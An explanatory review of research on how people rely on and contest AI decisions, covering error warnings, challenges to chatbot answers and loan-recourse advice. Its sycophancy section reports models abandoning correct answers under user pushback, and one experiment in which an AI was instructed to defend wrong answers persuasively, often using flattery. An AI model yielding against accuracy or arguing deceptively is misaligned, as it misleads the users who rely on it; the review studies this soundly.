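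People answered 28.4 per cent of these questions correctly without help and 38.3 per cent with the two answers, while the model alone scored 37.7 per cent. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise may have been chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that people gained mainly by adopting right suggestions, not by catching errors. The study had no version with only one answer, so it is unclear whether seeing a rival answer helped.

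### Warnings and sceptical instructions

A warning is much cheaper than a second model or a training exercise. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified pictures of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the right answer. A simulated AI advised on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, in all of which the same colour made up 60 per cent of the cells.

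In the first experiment, some participants read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 per cent were correct, and some read neither statement. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table compares how often participants accepted the wrong advice with how often they accepted right advice on samples that had the same proportions but the other colour in the majority. On easier samples, nearly everyone in every group followed the right advice. The values of d′ are calculated from the published averages.

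| Experiment | What people read | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | No accuracy figure | 95% | 29% | 2.2 |
| | "80% correct" | 94% | 20% | 2.4 |
| | "20% wrong" | 93% | 13% | 2.6 |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | 94% | 30% | 2.1 |
| | Warning | 94% | 17% | 2.5 |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 97% | 35% | 2.3 |
| | Warning | 95% | 32% | 2.1 |

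In the first two experiments, people who read about errors accepted less wrong advice than those who didn't, and almost as much right advice, which is a sign of better calibration. The third experiment repeated the second and found no significant difference between these groups while the AI was giving advice. A third group in that experiment worked without advice and misclassified only 4 per cent of the samples on which the AI was wrong. People who had the AI's help made about eight times as many errors on those samples, whether or not they had read about errors.

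Vicente and Matute recommend telling users about an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but their evidence for this is thin, because the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. Knowing the error rate was also not enough to stop people from accepting wrong advice. Participants who had read no figure later gave the most accurate estimate of the error rate (22 per cent, when the true rate was 17 per cent), but they had accepted wrong advice most often.

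The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. After the researchers switched off the AI in the third experiment, unwarned participants still made the AI's error in 24 per cent of their answers on these samples. The rate was 15 per cent among those who had read the warning and 6 per cent among those who had never received advice. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without advice, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. The warning added a sentence to a task of about 13 minutes and barely changed people's trust in medical AI.

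Telling people directly to be sceptical had even less effect in *Interacting with fallible AI*, the experiments with 131 people whose AI advice got worse partway through. Everyone learned that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. Some also read that people can often spot or sense its errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

Those who read the sceptical instruction accepted 85.1 per cent of right advice and 44.2 per cent of wrong advice. The others accepted 85.9 and 46.0 per cent. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, of about 1.2 in both groups, so the instruction at most made people very slightly more reluctant to accept any advice, right or wrong.

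The researchers also measured how much the AI improved people's ability to classify the images. The improvement was slightly smaller with the sceptical instruction (0.85, compared with 0.89), which they describe as a small tendency to worsen performance. But the instruction appeared to help in one of their four experiments, made no difference in another and appeared to do harm in two, so it probably had no consistent effect.

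The researchers compare their instruction to chatbot disclaimers and cite Bo and colleagues, who found that a disclaimer reduced over-reliance when it stayed on the screen throughout. A constant reminder may work better than one shown only at the start, but it could also reduce reliance on correct answers.

### What the successful designs share

The forcing functions and the first two warnings gave the best results, and in both cases people could find the error themselves. Anyone who looked carefully at the tissue samples could see the answer. In the meal experiment, people without an AI identified the right ingredient in 49 per cent of the meals on which the AI was wrong. People who saw its advice immediately did so in only 8 per cent, and forcing raised this to 27 per cent, recovering nearly half of the loss.

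People were much less able to recover with the hotel reviews. If they doubted the AI, they had only their own judgement to fall back on, which was not much better than a coin toss. Disagreement between the models could make people more independent without making them more accurate, and even with practice at finding faults, they could not reliably tell whether a stranger had really stayed at a hotel.

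This limits how useful such prompts can be, since people who can easily check every answer may not need the AI. The meal experiment is more encouraging, because the AI raised people's overall score from 42 per cent to about 57, and they could still catch some of its errors. Prompts, like the power to change an output, are most promising where the person has information the AI lacks. A bank could ask a loan applicant whether each debt in her file is hers before it asks her to accept a refusal. She could answer that much more reliably than a general question about whether the bank's model might be mistaken.

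## Arguing with a chatbot about its answer

Users can contest a chatbot's answer immediately by typing "Are you sure?" This is probably the most common way to challenge an AI, and certainly one of the easiest. Unlike an appeal against a loan refusal, it brings in no second reviewer, because the model that gave the answer also determines whether that answer changes. The user often adds no new information either.

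### When a challenge makes answers more accurate

A challenge can lead a model to correct a wrong answer or to abandon a right one. Let p be the share of answers that were right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a challenge, and s the share of right answers that it abandons. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − ps

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a user challenges every answer. If the model corrects half of its wrong answers (r = 0.5) and abandons a tenth of its right ones (s = 0.1), it gains five right answers and loses nine. Accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent, although the model was five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Of the 14 answers it changed, nine had been right, or about 64 per cent. That share would be somewhat lower if the model also replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones.

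*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) turns the formula into a break-even rule, under which a challenge raises accuracy only if p is below r ÷ (r + s), or 83 per cent in this example. The rule is harder to satisfy for more accurate models. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time and corrects half of its errors when challenged, challenges raise its accuracy only if it abandons fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

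People do not challenge every answer, and p in the formula is the accuracy of the answers they challenge. If a user questions only 20 of the 100 answers, including eight of the ten wrong ones, the model corrects four of those and abandons about one correct answer, so accuracy rises to nearly 93 per cent. If she picks 20 at random, it falls by about one point. Challenging the same model can therefore raise accuracy for a user who has some sense of when it is wrong and lower it for one who questions everything.

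### The first measurements, in 2023

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to yield to its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes gave up right answers, even after stating high confidence in them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

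That last figure counts apologies, which are much more common than changed answers in some models. When Lee challenged OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, it opened 80 per cent of its replies with a concession but abandoned only about 20 per cent of its correct answers.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause by analyzing about 15,000 pairs of replies. People had chosen the better reply in each pair and, other things being equal, were more likely to choose one that matched the user's views. Companies train assistants on choices like these, which may teach the assistants to agree with users.

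In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran 67,640 short conversations with ten models on tasks such as spotting logical fallacies. The models changed 46 per cent of their answers after a challenge, and their accuracy fell by 17 points on average. Every model changed wrong answers more readily than right ones but still lost accuracy. GPT-4, for instance, changed 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones, but because 88 per cent of its first answers were right, its accuracy fell by about six points.

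The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23.

### Room to reconsider

In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the models' replies after the challenge had a median length of 36 words. Lee's results suggest that such short replies could have hidden some of the models' ability to correct themselves. Lee gave small open models the same challenge that Sharma and colleagues used, on multiple-choice questions, and limited some replies to 96 tokens (words or parts of words) and others to 1,024. The break-even figures below come from the rule above.

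| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected (r) | Right answers abandoned (s) | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, many subjects | 96 tokens | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, many subjects | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | 93% | +3.9 points |
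| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74% | −1.2 points |

The two gains are statistically significant, but the two losses are not. Qwen3-4B corrected more than three times as many of its errors when it could work through the question again. It also abandoned somewhat more right answers, but it was wrong often enough on these questions that the corrections outnumbered the abandoned right answers.

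*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, a 2026 study of how models respond to other models' answers, found that unanimous wrong answers from peers misled models more than unanimous right answers corrected them. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, did not reliably reduce harmful changes to their answers while keeping the useful ones.

### Larger and newer models

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged the answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark, summarises the result as about 58 per cent sycophancy overall, with more changes from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Some of the objections named an alternative answer, so in those cases the models may have been copying the user instead of finding their own mistakes.

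*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The study replayed each conversation with and without the challenge to subtract the changes a model would have made anyway.

On moral questions, how often a model changed its verdict depended on the kind of objection. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the remark. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another, the difference was only five points. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more to the mild dispute (22 points) than to the opposite view (13 points), and Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts. Huang and Zhang did not score the verdicts as right or wrong, so a change was not necessarily a mistake.

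Six of the models also worked on arithmetic problems, which do have right answers. When the user mildly disputed its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It usually did so by recalculating. Under most of the polite challenges, at least 70 per cent of its replies contained written working, compared with 15 per cent when nobody challenged it. Most of the replies that showed working ended with the right answer.

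Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work. When the user asserted the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones. Only one of the two models was getting worse, but both would look sycophantic if we only counted changed answers.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, asked nine models to classify text, for example as safe or unsafe, and then challenged their verdicts. After one scripted challenge, GPT-5 changed 32 per cent of its verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 26 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7 per cent. Where correct labels were available, between 56 and 63 per cent of the changes under scripted challenges went from right to wrong, which is close to the 64 per cent in the worked example.

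The researchers deliberately chose borderline texts, which made the models change their verdicts more often. They also ran the OpenAI and Claude models without extended reasoning, which may have made them less able to correct themselves. The results therefore apply more to hasty judgements of hard cases than to everyday questions.

There is less evidence on the latest models. *FIGS* (2026), which evaluates whether models yield over several turns, gives an example in which Claude Fable 5.1 twice backs down over the wording of a family message because the user insists. One conversation shows that this can still happen, but not how often, and r and s cannot be measured for an opinion about a family message.

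### What the user adds to the challenge

A bare challenge can prompt a model to redo a calculation, but it cannot supply a fact the model lacks. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested small open models on short factual questions. Saying "I think that's wrong" made right answers unstable and repaired hardly any wrong ones. Lee's result differs, probably because Lee's models had several options to choose from and could reason their way to the right one.

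Tran then took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Further requests to answer again corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the phrasing. On one set of questions, giving it a retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76 per cent of such errors.

In many cases, the models accepted false information as readily as true information. They changed many right answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one, and in some tests, adding retrieved sentences that lacked the answer made up to 70 per cent of right answers wrong. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, likewise found that models were 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to give a particular answer in the end if the objection named it.

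A loan applicant who tells a bank's chatbot that a default belongs to somebody else gives it specific information that can correct an error. But an applicant who says this falsely may also persuade the chatbot, unless it can check the credit file.

### When the model refuses to change

Making a model less willing to change its answers can reduce sycophancy, but it also makes the model less likely to correct its errors. When Lee adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Accuracy stayed the same. In this test the model had to answer without reasoning first. Instructing it not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

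Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, makes a related distinction between willingness to update and selectivity, which means accepting correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. Across seven assistants, willingness to update did not guarantee selectivity. A model that yields less may have become more selective, or it may just have become less willing to update.

Written reasoning can also make a model less likely to abandon a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic answers as if it had written them. When a right answer came with a full and correct derivation, a challenge raised the rate at which the model abandoned it by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when only the final value was given.

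A derivation with an error in one step also made the resulting wrong answer less likely to change when challenged. Sonnet 4.6 still corrected 57 per cent of these wrong answers under one kind of dispute and 38 per cent under another, while abandoning only 6 and 4 per cent of the right answers with sound derivations. This is good selectivity, but by the break-even rule, challenges would still lower accuracy at these rates if more than about 90 per cent of the challenged answers were right. On a fresh set of problems, it was less clear that sound derivations made right answers less likely to be abandoned.

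When a user challenges a wrong answer, the chatbot may defend it persuasively. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by instructing GPT-4.5 to argue for right or wrong answers. Students first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with the AI.

At the end of one experiment, the AI challenged a correct answer that the student felt about 95 per cent sure of. When students could argue with the AI about it, 42 per cent switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 per cent when the AI gave only a one-line hint with no argument.

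The students' willingness to switch also depended on what they had learned from the first four conversations. Only some saw the correct answer after each question.

| Gave up a right answer after the last conversation | Saw the correct answers | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| AI had been right four times | 67% | 38% |
| AI had been wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Students who saw the answers relied much more on the AI with the good record. This was sensible, but it did not help them notice that the AI was wrong this time. Without the answers, students followed the consistently wrong AI at least as often as the consistently right one (48 versus 38 per cent, a difference that may have been chance).

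Students were somewhat sensitive to the quality of the arguments. In two earlier experiments, they first discussed a question they felt sure about, and switched to the AI's answer 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, they were no more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one. In the first experiment, discussing such a question raised students' average confidence from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent.

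These figures show that a conversation can make a person more certain without making them more likely to be right. They do not measure how often people lose arguments with ordinary chatbots, which are not instructed to deceive. Users who know little about a subject have the most reason to ask a chatbot about it, but they may also be the least able to judge its defence of an answer.

### What users do before and after the reply

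A person has to doubt an answer before challenging it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. Participants could look for answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some checked every time, while others never did. Whether they checked depended mostly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

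People agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its conversational style was warm. Those who consulted a second AI tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. Participants chose their own sources, so those who consulted a second AI may have differed from the others in ways that explain their higher accuracy.

Explanations can make people less likely to challenge a chatbot's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers. Citations and visible inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, which fits the idea that people find more errors when checking is easy.

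In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Those who missed the errors reported about as much trust as for sound reasoning, while those who noticed an error reported much less. But some pilot participants in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) distrusted a chatbot's cybersecurity advice and still followed it.

Visible errors reduce reliance, as they did in the early experiments on algorithm aversion. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it and win $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. The participants did not challenge the tool, and the experimenters made its failures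 obvious.

When a chatbot gives way to a challenge, the signal to the user is more ambiguous. She might conclude that the first answer was wrong, that the new one is wrong, or that a system so willing to admit mistakes deserves more trust. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of human choices suggests that people like agreement, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. Neither result shows whether people trust or follow a chatbot more after it concedes a point.

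None of these experiments measured the whole sequence, from a user's decision to challenge an answer to their later reliance on the chatbot. The tests of models used scripts to challenge every answer, so they do not show which answers real users would question. Jones and colleagues studied real people but instructed their AI to defend its assigned answer. The missing experiments would let people choose what to challenge, use an ordinary chatbot that can hold firm or give way, and record both the final answer and how readily people accept the chatbot's next right and wrong answers.

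How users respond to a changed answer could matter more than how often the model changes its answers. In the worked example, a user who always accepts the model's latest answer ends with 86 right out of 100, and one who ignores the changes keeps 90. A user who looks up the 14 questions on which the model changed its verdict, and finds the right answer to each, ends with 95.

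## Telling people how to get a better decision next time

A refused loan applicant often has nobody to argue with, but the bank may offer her advice on what to change before she applies again, which is known as recourse. Experiments suggest that recourse makes refusals easier to accept. It does much less to help people notice a wrong refusal, because the advice is calculated as if the refusal were right.

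### Recourse as a calculation

Recourse software looks for the cheapest feasible change to a person's data that would make the model decide in her favour:

choose x′ to minimise cost(x, x′), where x′ is feasible and model(x′) = "approve"

Here x is the data the bank holds about her, and x′ is the same data after the change. Feasible changes exclude impossible ones, such as becoming younger. The cost is a number that stands in for effort, usually based on how many items change and by how much.

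*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) traces the formula to two earlier papers. Wachter and colleagues (2017) proposed explaining a decision by finding the closest data that would have led to a different decision. Ustun and colleagues (2019) searched instead for changes that people could make, assuming that smaller changes take less effort.

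Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's yearly income is at least 2.9 times the amount. A woman asks for €10,000, so she needs an income of €29,000, and her file says €24,000. She could earn €5,000 more or borrow about €1,700 less. If the software picks the smallest percentage change, it will recommend the smaller loan (17 per cent less, compared with 21 per cent more income). If she needs the full €10,000, it will recommend earning €5,000 more.

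The result depends heavily on how the software defines cost and feasibility. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody had seriously tested the usual cost functions, either computationally or with people. The items in a file also affect each other. A raise may increase savings too, so software that treats income and savings as independent can recommend bigger changes than necessary.

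Many people can change very little, which limits the advice that can help them. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested an exact search on partly synthetic loan data. The search found realistic advice that would reverse the refusal for 96 per cent of applicants when they could change any of four things, 54 per cent when they could change two and 22 per cent when they could change one.

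Advice can also stop working if the model is updated while someone is following it. For example, a bank might update its model during the year an applicant spends raising her income. Researchers have therefore developed "robust" recourse, meaning advice that should still work after an update. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which tested the idea on 36 datasets, argues that insisting on robustness leaves people with fewer options and widens disparities between groups.

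### When the bank has the wrong income

The woman in the example actually earns €34,000, but someone at the bank typed a 2 instead of a 3. Her income was enough for the loan, but the bank has told her to earn €5,000 more.

The software calculated correctly from what it was given. It assumes that the recorded data and the model are correct, and its formula doesn't compare the record with her payslip or the model's predictions with what borrowers later did. If it had started from her true income, it would have found that she didn't need to change anything. The €5,000 measures only how far the typing error put her below the cut-off.

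Following the advice could hide the error permanently. If she finds a job that pays €39,000, the bank will approve the loan whether it records her income correctly or someone again enters €10,000 too little, because €29,000 is just enough. Either way, she will probably conclude that the advice was sound, and the bank can count her as a success. She will discover the error only if the bank refuses her again, for instance because it has reused the old figure.

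Defenders of recourse can reply that an alert reader would catch the mistake. According to *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022), Wachter and colleagues wanted their explanations to show why a decision was made, give people grounds to contest it, and tell them how to change it. A letter that says "you would have been approved with an income of €29,000" gives this applicant grounds to contest the refusal, because she knows she earns more. In the Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment, more than 90 per cent of people caught wrong data when they could compare it with their own profile.

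The reply is partly right, but it depends on how the advice is worded. "Earn €5,000 more" leaves out both the recorded income and the cut-off. "Earn 21 per cent more" is worse, since she will apply the percentage to her real salary and aim for a raise of about €7,100. The reply also depends on the error being in the item that the advice mentions. If the software recommends a smaller loan, she may apply for €8,200, get it, and never learn that the bank had her income wrong.

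A bank could avoid most of this by printing the data it used next to the advice. The applicant would then find the error by checking the data, and could do so even without the advice.

### When the model is at fault

Applicants can recognize wrong data because it contradicts something they know. A fault in the model can be harder to spot, because recourse software suggests only feasible changes, and this limit can remove the item that would expose the fault. If a model marks women down, for example, gender is a reason for refusal, but the software leaves it out because it isn't something an applicant can reasonably be advised to change.

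In a 2020 experiment reported in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021), 800 people imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. The algorithm used gender for only half of them, who were given the profile of a real woman it would have accepted if she had been a man. Within each half, groups of 100 received no explanation, a points table, a chart of how much each factor mattered, or advice on what to change. Everyone could then comment freely on the decision.

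| Explanation | Critical comments when the algorithm used gender | Critical comments when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Not reported |
| Points table | 51% | 35% |
| Chart of factors | 55% | 44% |
| What to change | 38% | 39% |

People who received advice criticised the sexist refusal no more often than the other refusal. They also criticised the sexist refusal significantly less than people who received no explanation. Their wish to contest it was lower too (37 per cent, compared with 58 per cent without an explanation), but that difference may have been due to chance.

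The advice contained a clue that the model was odd, since a cautious lender has little reason to prefer a larger loan. According to the advice, the bank would have accepted people if they had asked for between €3,000 and €4,000 instead of €1,500, or planned to repay within 12 months instead of 26.

John-Mathews concludes that a company that tests several kinds of explanation and keeps the one that attracts the fewest complaints would choose recourse here, without anyone intending to hide the discrimination.

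### Advice and the acceptance of a refusal

Other experiments have measured how recourse changes people's reactions when they cannot tell whether a refusal is right. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine applying to five banks for a home loan and being refused by an AI system at each. Each participant read all five refusal letters. One gave no explanation, two gave a reason (income or bank balance too low), and two gave advice (earn 10 per cent more or ask for a loan 10 per cent smaller). The average ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from the published estimates.

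| | No explanation | Reason | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the decision | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| Informational fairness | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Procedural fairness | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| Appeal of the bank as a lender | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |

Most of the improvement came from giving any explanation at all. Advice added a smaller but statistically significant improvement on every measure. Langer and Valera note that advice also tells people more about how the system works, so the extra detail may have pleased them as much as the prospect of being able to act on the refusal. Because everyone saw all five letters, the contrast with the bare refusal may also have enlarged the differences.

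Participants did not always prefer the easier advice. They thought it would be easier to borrow less than to earn more, but they found the bank less attractive when it suggested a smaller loan, presumably because they had imagined needing the money.

The letters listed the kinds of data the banks had used but not the figures, so participants could not have found an error. The experiment shows that advice lowers resistance to a refusal, but it cannot show whether the effect is larger for correct refusals than for mistaken ones. It also ends before anyone acts on the advice. Langer and Valera warn that people who follow the advice and are refused again may react especially badly.

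Tominaga and colleagues tested the formula's assumption that people want the smallest possible change. They recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan and asked each for 16 personal facts, such as their education, position and working hours. Two weeks later, each participant received an imaginary refusal and five plans for getting the loan. Each plan compared the participant's profile with that of a real person on a higher income and marked the differences as things to change.

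The researchers measured the size of a plan by counting the changes and adding up how large they were. Participants rated whether each plan was a reasonable explanation of the refusal and whether they would carry it out. Size made no difference to whether they found a plan reasonable. They were most willing to carry out the smallest plans, and their willingness fell as plans grew, then leveled off.

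Participants' comments help explain the first result. Some did not believe that a tiny change could have altered the decision. One, whose plan was to go from a junior college education to a university degree, wrote "That's it?" Others took a long list of changes as a fair account of their shortcomings. One participant, whose plan included a doctorate and two side jobs, wrote "Because I realize how much I'm not enough."

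None of the plans gave the real reason for the refusal. The imaginary lender refused any loan larger than a quarter of the applicant's income, and every participant had asked for a third of theirs. The researchers left income out of the plans so that people would react to a variety of changes. A participant could therefore have followed a plan exactly, for example by teleworking two more hours a day, and still been refused if her income had not risen. People who doubted the small plans were right to do so. The large plans left out the real reason too, so people who blamed themselves after reading them had accepted an irrelevant explanation.

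People's reactions to advice also depend on what they already thought of the refusal. The same researchers studied this with 534 people in another car loan scenario (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2026, *AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響*, in Japanese). Those who initially rejected the decision found the advice less reasonable and harder to act on, and they ended with a more negative attitude to the decision. Some became more accepting when they thought the advice explained the lender's criteria or offered a realistic plan.

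That pattern could be reassuring if people who reject a decision at first often do so because they know something is wrong with it. But they may instead dislike AI or bad news, and the experiment does not separate these reasons. The comments from the earlier experiment show that advice can seem to explain a lender's criteria without doing so.

People may be more likely to find a plan that suits them if they are offered several. NTT (2026), the Japanese telecommunications company where two of these researchers work, summarises a further experiment with 750 people. More variety made participants more willing to act when they had only a few plans to choose from, but made the mental effort more noticeable when they had many.

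### What happens when people reapply

Willingness to follow a plan is a poor guide to whether it works. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) ran three experiments that measured the results of reapplying. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications a model had rejected. Each student had a rating from zero to five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star.

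The students needed the internship quickly because they were struggling to pay their rent. The model had no data on this or on the timetable. The courses suggested in the feedback sometimes fitted into two semesters, but sometimes took three although a different choice would have worked in two. Counsellors earned a larger bonus the sooner a student succeeded, and nothing if the model refused the student again.

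All three experiments included a ranked list of the three most important skills. The first compared it with an example profile that the model would accept, which is the standard form of recourse. The second compared it with a bar chart of how much each skill mattered, and the third with two examples of acceptable profiles. Every participant used both kinds of feedback. In the table, the average number of semesters covers only successful applications where the timetable clashed with the feedback.

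| Experiment | Feedback | Successful | Semesters needed | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 people) | One example | 78.5% | 2.90 | 74% |
| | List of skills | 77.2% | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2 (100 people) | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.62 | 76% |
| | List of skills | 79.2% | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3 (102 people) | Two examples | 88.1% | 2.95 | 75% |
| | List of skills | 72.3% | 2.36 | 25% |

In every experiment, about three-quarters of participants liked the list least, yet in the first two it led to about as many successful applications as the alternative. When the timetable clashed with the feedback, the list also led to faster successful applications. Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so the alternative's average of 2.90 means that only about one in ten of its successful plans was as fast as possible, compared with slightly more than half with the list.

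Most people who saw an example copied it, even when that meant waiting for a course in the third semester. People who saw the list more often weighed a skill's importance against the time it would take. Upadhyay and colleagues call the copying over-reliance on the advice. The example correctly showed what would get a better decision from the model, but it left out something that mattered to the student, and participants who could see the problem often followed the example anyway.

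In the third experiment, however, two examples led to significantly more successful applications than the list did, whatever the timetable. They also led to faster ones when only one of the examples fitted into two semesters. A student who must get the internship eventually would do better with two examples, while one who will be evicted after two semesters might prefer the riskier list.

Preference was therefore a bad measure of usefulness, especially in the first two experiments. People said they liked examples because the examples were specific and made the choice easier. A bank that asked customers which letter they preferred would get the same answer, but would not learn how many had taken an unnecessarily slow route.

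The students were invented, the model was very simple, and the participants were not the people refused. The experiments also assumed that each refusal was correct and that the student had to improve, so they tested how well people use advice, not whether they would notice when it was unnecessary.

People may keep trying to improve even when they can see that a model is unfair. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which a total of 1,497 people repeatedly applied for simulated loans. An application cost 50 coins and an approval paid 100, so applying made financial sense when the chance of approval was above half. Before each later application, participants could pay to try to raise their credit score, or they could stop applying.

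For some participants, the model favoured one group over another, and they saw summaries of its decisions on both. Those in the disadvantaged group rated the model as less fair, but the bias did not change how willing people were to improve their scores or keep applying, even when the groups were men and women.

This may be sensible behaviour, since a person who needs a loan gains nothing by refusing to improve her score in protest. But it means a lender cannot take steady applications and rising credit scores as evidence that people accept its model, or that the model is fair to them.

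### When successful recourse makes decisions less accurate

Advice that succeeds in getting people approved can still make a model's decisions less accurate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven proved this in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2024), which compares a classifier's expected errors with and without recourse. The easiest change that gets a person approved moves them only just across the line between refusal and approval, where the model is often least certain.

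Suppose a bank approves applicants who are more likely than not to repay. It refuses 100 people who each have a 20 per cent chance of repaying. About 20 of these refusals are mistakes, because those people would have repaid. The bank then tells all 100 how to qualify, and they do just enough to be approved.

If the changes really improve their finances, each applicant now has a slightly better than 50 per cent chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and almost 50 default. Its mistakes about these people have risen from 20 to nearly 50, although its model is as good as before. If the changes affect only the data, for instance when applicants move a debt to an account the bank doesn't check, they still have a 20 per cent chance of repaying, and about 80 default.

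The result depends on the bank's approval threshold. If the bank approved only people with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying, and the advice really brought them up to that level, it would make about 10 mistakes instead of 20. If people made only cosmetic changes, it would still make about 80 mistakes.

The effects on applicants matter as well as accuracy. In the case of real improvement, about 50 people repay a loan the bank would otherwise have refused them, and all 100 are in better financial shape. But those who default may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Fokkema and colleagues also show that a lender that expects to have to offer recourse can have an incentive to change its model, sometimes in ways that harm applicants.

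An approval after following advice is therefore weak evidence to the applicant that she can afford the loan. It shows that she has met the model's requirement, probably by a narrow margin.

### When people learn their scores

Some transparency rules require only that people learn how a system scored them. Knowing a score could help someone challenge it, but it can also change the behaviour the score is supposed to predict.

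Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied this with a trust game. An investor can keep ten units of money or give them to a borrower. If the investor gives them away, the researchers triple the amount, and the borrower decides how much of the 30 units to return. Participants played the borrower. A machine-learning model used their survey answers to predict whether they would return more than ten units, which would leave the investor better off.

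In the main version, borrowers knew that the investor would see the prediction before deciding. Before learning their own prediction, they said how much they would return if it was favourable and how much if it was unfavourable. This let the researchers see how the same person would respond to a right prediction and to a wrong one.

Borrowers moved towards the prediction even when it was wrong. Bauer and Gill give two explanations that fit the results. The score may act as an anchor, a starting point that shapes a person's idea of what others expect. An unfavourable score may also give the borrower an excuse to keep the money. If the investor gave it despite a warning that the borrower would keep it, the borrower can tell herself that the investor did not mind much.

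The effect was smaller among participants who learned that human experts had made the prediction, because borrowers drew different conclusions about an investor who overrode human experts than about one who overrode an algorithm.

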